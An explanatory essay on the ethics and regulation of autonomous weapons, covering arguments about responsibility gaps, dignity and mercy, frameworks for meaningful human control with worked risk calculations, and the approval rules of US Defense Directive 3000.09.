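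1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, if they were careful and disclosed the weapon's limits, because a machine that learns may make choices they could neither control nor predict.
3. The commander cannot, because orders influence such a machine's choices but do not determine them.
4. The machine cannot, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires suffering.
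5. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that having someone answer for enemy deaths is the least respect an army owes its enemies. Otherwise, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". The families of the dead also deserve to know who killed their relatives and why. As for the fourth premise, a machine that could suffer in a way that mattered would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would no longer spare anyone.

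The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for such cases in 2004. The gap exists only if a machine is independent enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but not independent enough to bear any itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the argument as incoherent, but Sparrow argues that this middle category already exists, because child soldiers act independently but are too young to be fully responsible.

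Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the example of child soldiers counts against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, abducted children and made them fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who armed the children are clearly responsible for the killings. Giving a deadly task to someone who is not competent to perform it is negligent, and whoever does so is responsible for the result. Simpson and Müller accept that there can be a gap in responsibility when adults could not have foreseen a killing, as when two ten-year-olds murder a toddler, but an army that arms a weapon expects it to kill.

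This reply works well when a commander launches an unreliable weapon. It works less well if the weapon has proved as reliable as soldiers, since launching it is then hardly negligent. For such cases, Simpson and Müller distinguish responsibility from blame. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths are nobody's fault. A company that sells a malaria drug knowing that it makes a few patients hallucinate is responsible for the hallucinations, but may not be to blame for them. Sparrow also accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that make such deaths typical.

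Simpson and Müller think it matters more whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. Suppose that ten soldiers and two villagers die if soldiers patrol a district, while four villagers die if robots patrol it instead. The robots save eight lives overall, but they double the danger to the villagers to keep the soldiers safe, and that might be too unfair to allow. Robots that killed two villagers or fewer would be much easier to defend, even if nobody were to blame for those deaths.

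Alternatively, someone could volunteer. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the weapon does. This removes the unfairness to the officer, who has agreed to it, and gives the families someone to question. But signing for 10,000 drones does not make a general guilty of a massacre. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have divided the responsibility gap into four, including a culpability gap and a public accountability gap. The general's signature could close the public accountability gap while leaving the culpability gap open.

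Responsibility could also be shared among programmers, manufacturers and commanders, an option Heyns suggested considering in 2013. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that laypeople already divide responsibility among people and AI. But Heyns (2017) later warned that "if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is."

An example from ordinary combat suggests how much of Sparrow's argument holds. In 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls telling his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his. He does not seem to have been negligent, yet it mattered that he could say this. An officer who launched an autonomous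 weapon could say the same about the launch, but not about the choice of target.

### Dignity

The philosopher John Danaher has argued that responsibility gaps can sometimes be desirable, because they relieve people of the burden of tragic choices. Heyns thinks that somebody ought to carry that burden. His argument also covers enemy soldiers whom the law permits an army to kill:

1. People who have lost their legal protection from attack keep their dignity.
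2. Respecting that dignity requires a human being to consider whether force is really necessary in the particular case, and to take the death on their conscience.
3. People who program or activate a fully autonomous weapon decide in advance, about hypothetical cases, and the machine that settles the rest has no understanding of what a life is worth.
4. Such a weapon therefore violates the dignity of the people it kills, however accurate it is.

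Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, which requires judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria. Even if the judges applied the criteria without a mistake, many people would still see a violation of the right to life, because nobody considered whether each particular person had to die. Heyns also draws on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the law of war implicitly requires a human being to make the decision to use lethal force. Asaro concludes that people cannot delegate that decision, so every killing by an autonomous weapon is arbitrary.

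The main objection to the dignity argument is that other weapons treat their victims no better. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, examined the argument in *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog. Critics of autonomous weapons often draw on Immanuel Kant, who based dignity on people's capacity to govern themselves by moral principles, but a missile or an air strike destroys that capacity just as thoroughly. Dignity might instead mean the high rank of human beings, as the philosopher Jeremy Waldron suggests, so that being killed by something lower would be an insult. Pop replies that a fatal virus would then violate its victim's dignity too. A published response to *Robots and respect* makes a similar objection to Sparrow's later claim that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for enemy combatants, calling the supposed difference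 from accepted weapons illusory.

The objection is stronger for some weapons than for others. A gunner who shells a trench may never see the people in it, but somebody has decided to attack that trench at that hour because of what its defenders are doing. Nobody makes such a decision about the person who steps on a mine months after soldiers laid it. Heyns and Sparrow both accept that the objection applies to mines, and they condemn anti-personnel mines on similar grounds. Their objection is therefore to killing people whose case nobody has considered, rather than to software, and it is hard to say how specific that consideration must be.

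Heyns asks for less than his language about algorithms suggests. He wants human deliberation "somewhere in the decision-making loop", not necessarily before each shot. A commander who sends a munition against one trench for five minutes has arguably deliberated as much as a gunner would. But a commander who lets the munition search a province for nine hours has considered little beyond a type of target.

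*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* proposes to judge the weapon by its conduct alone. Its basic standard is that the attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from others, not target non-combatants, and keep incidental harm to them to a minimum. A weapon that behaved like a responsible combatant could pass. Heyns would reject this test because he thinks how a decision is reached matters as well as the result. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. But a shell cannot act for reasons either, and the commander who launches an autonomous weapon can have reasons as good as those of the gunner who fires a shell.

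The hardest question for Heyns is whether dignity matters more than saving lives. He accepts that autonomous weapons might one day save very large numbers of lives, but he would still prohibit them if they lacked meaningful human control. Such control requires people to have enough information, time and authority to answer for each use of force. He points out that human rights law prohibits torture even where it would save lives. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because it violated the passengers' dignity.

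Both examples are imperfect comparisons because they involve harming some people to save others. Suppose a campaign would kill 100 civilians if soldiers fought it and 60 if autonomous weapons did. Before it begins, no civilian knows who will be among the dead. The same civilians would face both the indignity and the lower risk, and most would presumably accept that trade. For enemy soldiers, however, greater accuracy may only make death more certain. The dignity argument is more persuasive when made on their behalf than as a reason to let more civilians die.

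### Mercy and refusal

In December 1943 the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler came upon a damaged Allied bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for the Knight's Cross, a high decoration, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns uses the story to show the human judgment that autonomous weapons would remove. Until now, the law has had to permit a killing in war, and a human being has had to think it warranted. Lawyers describe an attack that is permitted but not warranted as "lawful, but it's awful". A weapon that fires whenever the law permits will kill some people whom a soldier would have spared.

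The usual reply is that soldiers' feelings also make them kill people they should spare. Heyns himself wrote in 2013 that robots would not typically act out of revenge, panic or prejudice, and that they do not rape. This is a good reason to expect machines to make fewer unlawful attacks. But if a machine makes as many unlawful attacks as soldiers do, its lack of fear and anger is no further advantage, because the soldiers' record already includes the effects of those feelings. If such a machine also never shows mercy, it kills more people overall.

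Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers have 1,000 opportunities to kill a lawful target and decline 30 of them, and also wrongly kill 20 protected people. A machine that takes every opportunity and wrongly kills 5 would cause 15 fewer unlawful deaths but 30 more lawful ones. It would be the better choice only for someone who thinks an unlawful death is more than twice as bad as a lawful one. Many people would think so, and an army might not regard the 30 additional lawful deaths as a loss at all, since an enemy bomber crew that is spared can attack again.

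Nobody knows how often soldiers decline a lawful shot, so the argument rests on anecdotes. Designers could also build in restraint, for instance by making a weapon ignore fleeing soldiers. Such rules would cover only situations someone had anticipated, and Heyns suspects the arms market would favour weapons that use all the force the law allows.

Refusal also matters politically. A ruler who wants to massacre demonstrators needs many people willing to shoot, and some may refuse. Heyns's 2013 report cites the observation that robots "do not question their commanders or stage coups d'état", and Human Rights Watch, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), expects governments to use autonomous weapons in law enforcement as well as war. Soldiers have often obeyed such orders, so their possible refusal is an unreliable safeguard. Still, making autonomous weapons more accurate would not address the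 danger of losing that safeguard, and might make the weapons more useful to the ruler.

### Could using them become a duty?

Arkin, who proposed the ethical governor, thinks morality may eventually favour autonomous weapons. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, makes an argument with these steps:

1. Soldiers persistently break the law of war, for reasons that include fear, frustration and the desire for revenge.
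2. Engineers can design machines without those emotions and without a drive to protect themselves, so the machines can hold fire when identification is uncertain.
3. If such machines complied with the law better than soldiers, and did the job as well, using them would save civilians.
4. There may then be a moral duty to use them.

He adds that stress makes people ignore evidence that contradicts their expectations, and gives the *Vincennes* as an example. To support the last step, he cites Human Rights Watch, which had argued that armies attacking cities should use precision-guided munitions.

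Arkin's claims about the present are modest. He expects machines to outperform soldiers eventually, but "not soon and not easily", and he supported Heyns's call for a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. He would use the weapons only alongside soldiers and in narrow missions. His examples in *Communications of the ACM* are clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarized zone.

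The second step needs more support than it gets. A machine without fear is not necessarily cautious, because someone has to decide how much risk it should take. An army with few robots, or expensive ones, might set them to fire first. Evidence from a prototype set to sacrifice itself would reveal little about a weapon with different settings.

The comparison with soldiers on the battlefield is also too narrow. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is in no physical danger either, and an army could give that pilot the same software for advice. Suppose soldiers on the spot wrongly killed 20 people per 1,000 encounters, remote pilots 12, remote pilots with the software 6, and the autonomous weapon also 6. The weapon would do far better than the soldiers, but none of the improvement would come from letting it fire by itself. Arkin notes that abuses occur with piloted drones too, so the result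 of a real comparison is hard to guess without the large trials needed to measure error rates. Ramos believes software that flagged contradictions in his information might have changed the outcome in 2009, but he still opposes letting software make the decision in close ground combat.

Even a weapon that won every such trial might not save lives overall. Heyns warned that leaders may go to war more readily when their own soldiers are not at risk. If autonomous weapons cut deaths per war by 40% but the number of wars rose by two-thirds, total deaths would stay the same. No battlefield trial could measure whether wars became more frequent. Drones and high-altitude bombing may already have made leaders more willing to go to war, so the added effect of autonomy would be hard to isolate.

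Heyns and Arkin partly agree. Heyns thinks there may be an obligation to use a machine that targets more accurately than soldiers if it is under meaningful human control. He would hold it to a higher standard than the average soldier, partly because soldiers tend to judge one another leniently. He and Arkin disagree about machines that do better than soldiers without such control.

### Which weapons do the objections reach?

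| Objection | Weapon aimed at missiles | Weapon aimed at tanks or radars with crews | Weapon aimed at people | If a person sets narrow limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fairly take the blame | Applies if it kills someone by mistake | Applies | Applies | Mostly disappears |
| Dignity | Applies only to bystanders | Applies to the crew and bystanders | Applies most directly | Disappears if deliberation about the attack is enough |
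| Mercy | Hardly applies | Applies to the crew | Applies | Remains unless someone can see the target and stop the attack |

The responsibility argument could apply to any autonomous weapon, because any of them might kill someone. But Sparrow wrote it for future machines that form their own beliefs and values. He accepted that the weapons of 2007 resembled long-range artillery, whose commanders answer for shells that land in the wrong place. A Harpy that matches radio signals to a profile is much more like artillery than like his imagined aircraft. Tight limits on area, time and targets strengthen the comparison, because the commander can then foresee most of what the weapon might do.

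The objections from dignity and mercy are strongest for weapons aimed at people. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* calls for a ban on those weapons in particular. The line between targeting people and targeting objects is blurred, since a weapon that targets tanks will usually kill the people inside them. But a tank's target profile describes something inherently threatening, whereas a profile of a person reduces a human being to heat, shape and movement. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles raises neither objection unless it endangers bystanders.

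Heyns says his concerns about life and dignity do not arise where human control is meaningful. He gives the example of a weapon that enters a building to kill one commander whom a person has identified, and strikes soon after its release, when the alternative might be to flatten the building with civilians inside. Even so, he would consider a general ban if armies were likely to misuse the weapon elsewhere. Sparrow finds something wrong even with autonomous targeting in restricted domains, though he concedes in *Robots and respect* that the case for it is stronger than critics usually admit.

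Narrow limits on where and when a weapon may attack do least to answer the argument from mercy. A commander who confines a munition to one trench for five minutes can be held responsible for the attack and has thought about who is there. If the soldiers in the trench are asleep, they are still lawful targets. A person watching them might decide not to fire, but a munition working alone would attack unless someone had programmed it to spare them.

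## How can people keep control without approving every strike?

A commander who confines a munition to one trench for five minutes has some control over what it attacks, even though nobody approves the strike. Since 2013, campaigners, armies and diplomats have argued about how much control of this kind is enough, mostly using the term "meaningful human control".

The campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in a critique of British policy. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and argued that this could be legal. Article 36 replied that people would set some parameters for any mission, but that this alone was clearly not enough. It asked for meaningful control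 over each attack. The people planning an attack would need to know the target area, the aim of the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why the software proposed a particular object. A person would have to actively start the attack, and those responsible would have to answer for the result.

*Key elements of meaningful human control* (Article 36, 2016) starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, is not in control either, even though they are in the loop.

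### Control over what?

Other people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that the shorter phrase could refer to control over the weapon, over its selection and engagement of targets, or over attacks. Someone can have one of these kinds of control without another. For example, a sailor who can switch off a Phalanx controls the weapon but not its choice of targets. A pilot who releases a sensor-fuzed bomb over one column of tanks controls the attack, but not which tank each munition hits.

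Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several targets. But it worries that armies will define "an attack" so broadly that it covers a whole province for a week, and that human control would then amount to a single approval for every strike in that period. It therefore wants a person to make a new legal judgment before a weapon moves from one attack to the next.

The strictest critics want a person closely involved in every attack. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, from the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, argues that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee control over individual attacks. Asaro requires a person to decide to start each attack near the time it happens. Roorda, who studied NATO's targeting procedures, argues that following them properly provides enough human control, even if nobody takes part in the engagement. A nine-hour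 Harpy flight could pass Roorda's test if its planners followed the procedures properly, but it would fail Asaro's because the last human decision might come eight hours before the strike.

### Responding to reasons, and someone who understood

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted an account of when people are responsible for their own actions, and set two conditions, both of which a system must meet.

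Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. "System" here includes the operators, their displays and their procedures as well as the machine. We can check this condition by asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. For example, a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies did well, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

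Under the tracing condition, at least one person who helped to design or use the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but think that only the army is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Then nobody meets the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

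The crew of a ship with a Phalanx gun wants to destroy whatever is about to hit the ship and to spare airliners and friendly aircraft. The gun responds to the first reason but not the second, and the flight paths and safe zones that the crew loads only partly make up for this. Gun and crew together can therefore satisfy the tracking condition far out at sea but fail it near an airport. The tracing condition requires the officer who switches the gun on to understand this. On Hawley's account, the officer who readied the Patriot launchers before the F/A-18 shootdown lacked this kind of understanding.

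A Harpy searching a populated province for nine hours does worse. It would attack a radar even if the radar stood on a school roof, or if headquarters had called off the raid that made the radar worth attacking. Its commander may understand the seeker perfectly and still not know who will be near a radar in the eighth hour. If the same weapon searched for 20 minutes over an area that troops had just checked, far fewer of the facts it cannot detect would have time to change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this kind of solution. On their account, planners can keep a self-driving car under control by giving it a lane without cyclists, even if the car cannot deal with cyclists safely.

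An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack and is plainly guilty. The conditions also don't specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or whose reasons those must be. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) devotes half its length to clearing up an ambiguity before trying to make the theory easier for designers to apply.

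### Is the phrase too vague to apply?

An engineer cannot build a weapon to a standard of "meaningful" control, and an officer cannot use that standard to judge whether nine hours is too long. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, complain that the term still has no universal definition or common technical standard. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) had left diplomats to work out when control stops being meaningful.

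Article 36 answers that any other adjective, such as "appropriate" or "sufficient", would be just as vague until states agreed on what it required. The word only signals that some threshold exists. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call this a "constructive ambiguity" that helps states talk to each other, but they also want the term's content made more precise. The UN expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves the same question open. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, keeps the older phrase. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the choice of term as less important than what it covers.

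Vagueness alone is a weak objection, since the law of war already depends on words like "excessive" and "feasible". But armies have decades of manuals and cases to help them apply those words, and much less guidance on "meaningful".

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes scoring human control from 0 to 1. In its example, the ability to override the weapon counts for 0.30. Understanding the weapon and predicting its actions count for 0.25 each, and having time to intervene and being able to audit decisions afterwards count for 0.10 each. The score a weapon needs rises with the probability that its most civilian-looking target is civilian. This is sensible because it requires more control in a town than at sea.

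Adding up the parts is riskier, because a weapon that its users understood, predicted and audited perfectly would score 0.6 even if nobody could override it or had time to try. The score was designed for cyber weapons. The paper describes the weights as illustrative and reports finding no published study that had measured them, so for now the score works better as a checklist than as a pass mark.

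### Limits on the weapon, the setting and the supervision

A more practical approach is to list what people can restrict. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, sorts the possible restrictions into three types. Each compensates differently for the user not knowing exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

The first family restricts the weapon itself. Users can limit the types of target, the area, the time, the size of the explosion and the number of shots, and can have the weapon return or destroy itself if it strays. These limits prevent attacks on the wrong kind of object and cap the damage from a fault. They also let some military targets escape, such as tanks just beyond the boundary and soldiers who switch from armoured vehicles to ordinary pickups. A boundary works only if the weapon can determine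 its position, which an enemy can prevent by jamming satellite navigation. Limits on target type can also fail, because a tank abandoned by its crew can still match the profile and be attacked. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon alone will be enough in most modern combat.

The second group of measures controls the setting. Commanders can choose a place with no civilians, or keep civilians out with exclusion zones and radio warnings at sea and in the air, and with barriers and signs on land. A weapon is much less likely to mistake a civilian object for a target when few civilian objects are present. But warnings also reveal to the enemy where an attack is coming, guarding a perimeter takes troops, and the approach rules out many of the places where people fight.

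Minefields show how control over the setting can fail. Armies fenced them and put up signs, but civilians kept getting hurt, and many states eventually banned anti-personnel mines. Civilians who ignore a warning, or never see it, keep their legal protection, so an exclusion zone does not allow a commander to treat everyone inside it as an enemy.

The third family is supervision, in which people receive information from the weapon and can veto an attack or shut the weapon down. Only supervision lets people respond to something nobody foresaw, such as a bus entering the valley 40 minutes after launch. It requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam or use to locate the operator, and enough people to do the supervising. Boulanin and colleagues quote the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who recommend one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Ten drones with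 one payload each would therefore need 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 people, which would not help an army that bought the drones because it was short of pilots.

Supervision fails if the link breaks, if the strike happens too fast, or if the supervisor has stopped paying attention, as people watching reliable machines often do. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes some new weapons that select targets for themselves only when they lose contact with their operators. Nobody can supervise these weapons while they are selecting targets, so their users have to set the other limits without counting on supervision.

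Boulanin and colleagues expect most uses to need all three families of limits, with one tightened where another is weak. Diplomats have since taken up the first family. The UN expert group's draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), calls for states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, but gives no figures for any of them. Human Rights Watch objected in January 2026 that the draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to a working paper by the ICRC (2026), a newer draft had restored those four requirements by August, this time for the weapon's operation and functioning.

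### How much a smaller area helps

A rough calculation can compare some of these limits. Suppose a munition searches an area and might mistake civilian vehicles for targets. The expected number of wrong engagements is about

D × A × p

where D is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, A is the area searched in square kilometres, and p is the chance that the weapon mistakes any one of them for a target. With D = 5, A = 4 and p = 0.01, the munition encounters 20 civilian vehicles and wrongly engages 0.2 of them on average, or one in every five missions.

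| Choice | Vehicles per km² | Area (km²) | Chance of a mistake | Expected wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 5 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Smaller area | 5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Emptier place | 0.5 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Better recogniser | 5 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Smaller area in an emptier place | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

Finding a place with a tenth of the traffic helps exactly as much as making the recogniser ten times as accurate. A commander with good reconnaissance might find such a place in an afternoon, while engineers might need years to improve the recogniser that much.

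Searching a smaller area leads to fewer mistakes per mission, but not necessarily fewer per target destroyed. Suppose there is one enemy tank per square kilometre, spread evenly, and the munitions hit every tank they find. The original plan destroys four tanks with 0.2 wrong engagements, or one mistake per 20 tanks. Searching half a square kilometre destroys half a tank on average with 0.025 wrong engagements, which is the same rate. Eight of these smaller missions would cover the original four square kilometres and result in the same 0.2 wrong engagements.

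Shrinking the area lowers the harm per tank only if the commander knows where the tanks are. If reconnaissance shows all four inside the same half square kilometre, the rate falls to one mistake per 160 tanks. Eight short missions do, however, give a person eight chances to reconsider.

Longer searches also increase the expected number of wrong engagements, because traffic moves. If ten more civilian vehicles enter the original area every hour, a 20-minute search encounters about 23 vehicles and a nine-hour search encounters 110. The expected number of wrong engagements rises from about 0.23 to 1.1, provided the weapon has enough shots. Article 36 likewise argues that a larger area and a longer time always reduce control if the surroundings are equally complex, though a large stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

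The formula assumes that p is the same for every vehicle. But the recogniser may identify most vehicles correctly and mistake one model of farm lorry for a target every time, so the mistakes would cluster around the farms that own that model. The formula also counts only mistaken identity, not harm to bystanders near a genuine target.

### Three missions

Which human choice best protects civilians depends on the mission. These invented figures illustrate how much three missions can differ.

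| Mission | Civilian objects or people per km² | Area (km²) | Chance of a mistake | Expected wrong engagements | Choice that does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending a ship far out at sea | 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | What counts as a target, and when to switch the weapon on |
| Striking armour in an emptied area | 0.5 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Where and when to search |
| Attacking fighters in a town | 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 5 | Whether to attack each person |

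The ship has the worst recogniser of the three but makes the fewest mistakes. Hardly anything civilian flies fast and straight at a warship in mid-ocean, so a narrow target profile and a sensible decision about when to activate the gun prevent nearly all mistakes. A veto adds little, since the crew has only seconds to use it. For a ship facing many missiles at once, Boulanin and colleagues recommend stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings to make up for the weak supervision. When the profile is too broad and friendly aircraft are nearby, the weapon can shoot one down, as happened with the Tornado.

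In the strike on armour, whoever confirmed that the area was empty provides most of the protection. The main danger is that people come back, perhaps to feed animals or fetch belongings. A short mission soon after the last reconnaissance flight reduces that danger, and a working link would let someone call off the attack if a car appeared. If the check was wrong and the area held 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the same weapon's expected number of wrong engagements would rise from 0.01 to 0.4.

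In the town, the weapon searches a square only 500 metres on a side, but 500 civilians are in it. To keep the expected number of wrong engagements to 0.02, the recogniser would have to mistake no more than one civilian in 25,000 for a fighter. If it flags 5 civilians and 19 of the 20 fighters present, about a fifth of the people it flags are civilians. Limiting the weapon to two shots would cut the expected number of civilians attacked from 5 to about 0.4, but each shot would still have about a one-in-five chance of being aimed at a civilian.

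In a town, fighters often differ from civilians only in their conduct, which can change within seconds. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that weapons aimed at people are likely to need supervision or direct human control in all circumstances, and the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people. If a person selects each target, the weapon is no longer autonomous, though it can still steer itself and follow the chosen target.

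### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to develop autonomous weapons and then restrict them to keep control. They argue that an enemy will jam the links that supervision needs, and that waiting for a person gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. They would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", modelled on mission command, a practice with Prussian roots. Under mission command, a commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. In their version, a subordinate could be a machine.

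Their objection is strong against constant supervision but much weaker against the other two families. A time limit or a boundary needs no communications link and does not slow the weapon down within those limits. Armies already buy weapons with restricted autonomy. *Stop Saying "AI"* lists anti-radar weapons, anti-tank weapons, and long-range missiles that pick one ship out of a group, all of which make the final selection within limits that people set beforehand. Armies also want some of these limits themselves, because an unpredictable weapon endangers their own troops.

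Treating the machine as a subordinate raises its own difficulties. Hepworth and colleagues list mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, as not applying to machines, and the commander's intent as applying only in part. A lieutenant ordered to protect a river crossing would reconsider attacking nearby tanks on learning that headquarters had cancelled the crossing. For a munition, someone would have to translate the order into an area, a time limit and a list of target types, the same limits that Boulanin and colleagues recommend.

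The objection is strongest for targets that nobody has located. A Harpy confined to half a square kilometre would be almost useless against radars whose positions its crew does not know. But the limits do not all have to be tight at once, because the expected number of wrong engagements is the product of the three numbers. Suppose a region has one civilian radar per 100 square kilometres, and the weapon mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a military one. It could then search 1,000 square kilometres with an expected 0.01 wrong engagements, the same as in the strike on armour. A commander would still need to find out who lives beside the military radars, because that figure does not include harm to people near correctly identified targets.

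## What does the United States require of those who build and deploy these weapons?

No U.S. statute limits how large an area an autonomous weapon may search, or for how long. The main U.S. rules are in Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The department can change the directive without asking Congress, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered it to make changes. Congress has been working on its own rules, and Anthropic, an AI supplier, tried to set a limit through its contract.

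### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive's central rule, designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The U.S. Department of Defense does not define "appropriate" in the text. The level can vary with the weapon and the mission, and the judgment can come before launch. An officer who picks the area, the hour and the type of target radar for a weapon like the Harpy has exercised some judgment, and the department decides whether that is enough.

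The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, including those that target people, and it does not require a human in the loop. Much of it explains how to get approval for weapons that engage targets without further human action.

In June 2026, a Defense Department official described Directive 3000.09 differently, saying that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive's text does not say this, and it is not true of a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, whose crew can stop the gun but does not approve its shots. The official may have meant only that a person always switches the weapon on. In the same statement, the official also promised a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions", a narrower commitment that depends on which decisions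 the department considers critical.

### Design and testing

The directive is more specific about a weapon's controls, which must clearly indicate which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take by itself. They must also show the weapon's status and give clear steps for turning its functions on and off. A Patriot battery that fired because an officer ordered its launchers to "ready" would have had difficulty meeting these requirements.

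Before a weapon enters service, tests must give "sufficient confidence" that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. They must also show that it keeps to the time and area its users intended, and that failures are unlikely and limited in their effects. The directive gives no figures for these requirements. Instead, it assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Officials could therefore accept 100 trials without a failure, or require 3,000.

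In the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. It does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. This clarification is reasonable, but the department decides what is acceptable.

Testing continues after a weapon enters service. Engineers must check that software changes have not weakened its safety features, and commanders need a way to notice when the surroundings have changed enough to require new tests. Before the weapon is fielded, its developers must also show that they can reprogram it quickly. This matters when many weapons share a flaw, but it helps only after someone has noticed the flaw.

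### Who has to approve the weapon

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Fielding means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use, so labeling a weapon experimental does not exempt it from review if troops are using it in combat.

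Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, and target only equipment;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and target only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

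None of these exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that targets people. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including the standard of human judgment, the tests and a legal review.

Suppose the Navy wanted a new version of the Phalanx. It would fall under the second exemption because a crew would supervise it and it would defend a crewed ship against missiles. Staff would have to document the reason for the exemption before development and again before fielding. The gun would still go through the ordinary process for buying weapons, including tests and legal review. If a commander later wanted to set it up ashore to fire at people approaching a fence, the exemption would no longer apply, and the commander would first need the senior officials' approval.

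The exemption depends on how little time the defenders have and what they are aiming at, not on how much friendly or civilian traffic is overhead. It is easy to justify for a ship far out at sea. But Patriot batteries defending a base seem to qualify too, and they killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

Now suppose the Air Force wanted to develop a loitering munition like the Harpy. This weapon would hunt for radars over enemy territory with nobody supervising it, so no exemption would apply. At the first review, the three officials would have to verify several things about the design and the plans for using it:

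1. Commanders could exercise appropriate judgment, given how the Air Force intends to plan and launch its missions.
2. The munition would stay within the intended time and area. If it could not, it would have to end the engagement or ask an operator, and without a radio link it could only end the engagement.
3. The way it selects targets, together with the way troops use it, would account for risks to anything that is not a target, such as a radar at a civilian airport.
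4. The design would make failures, tampering and hacking less likely and less harmful.
5. The Air Force had a plan for realistic tests.
6. Department lawyers had completed a preliminary legal review.

If the munition used AI, the officials would also check for plans to follow the department's ethical principles for it.

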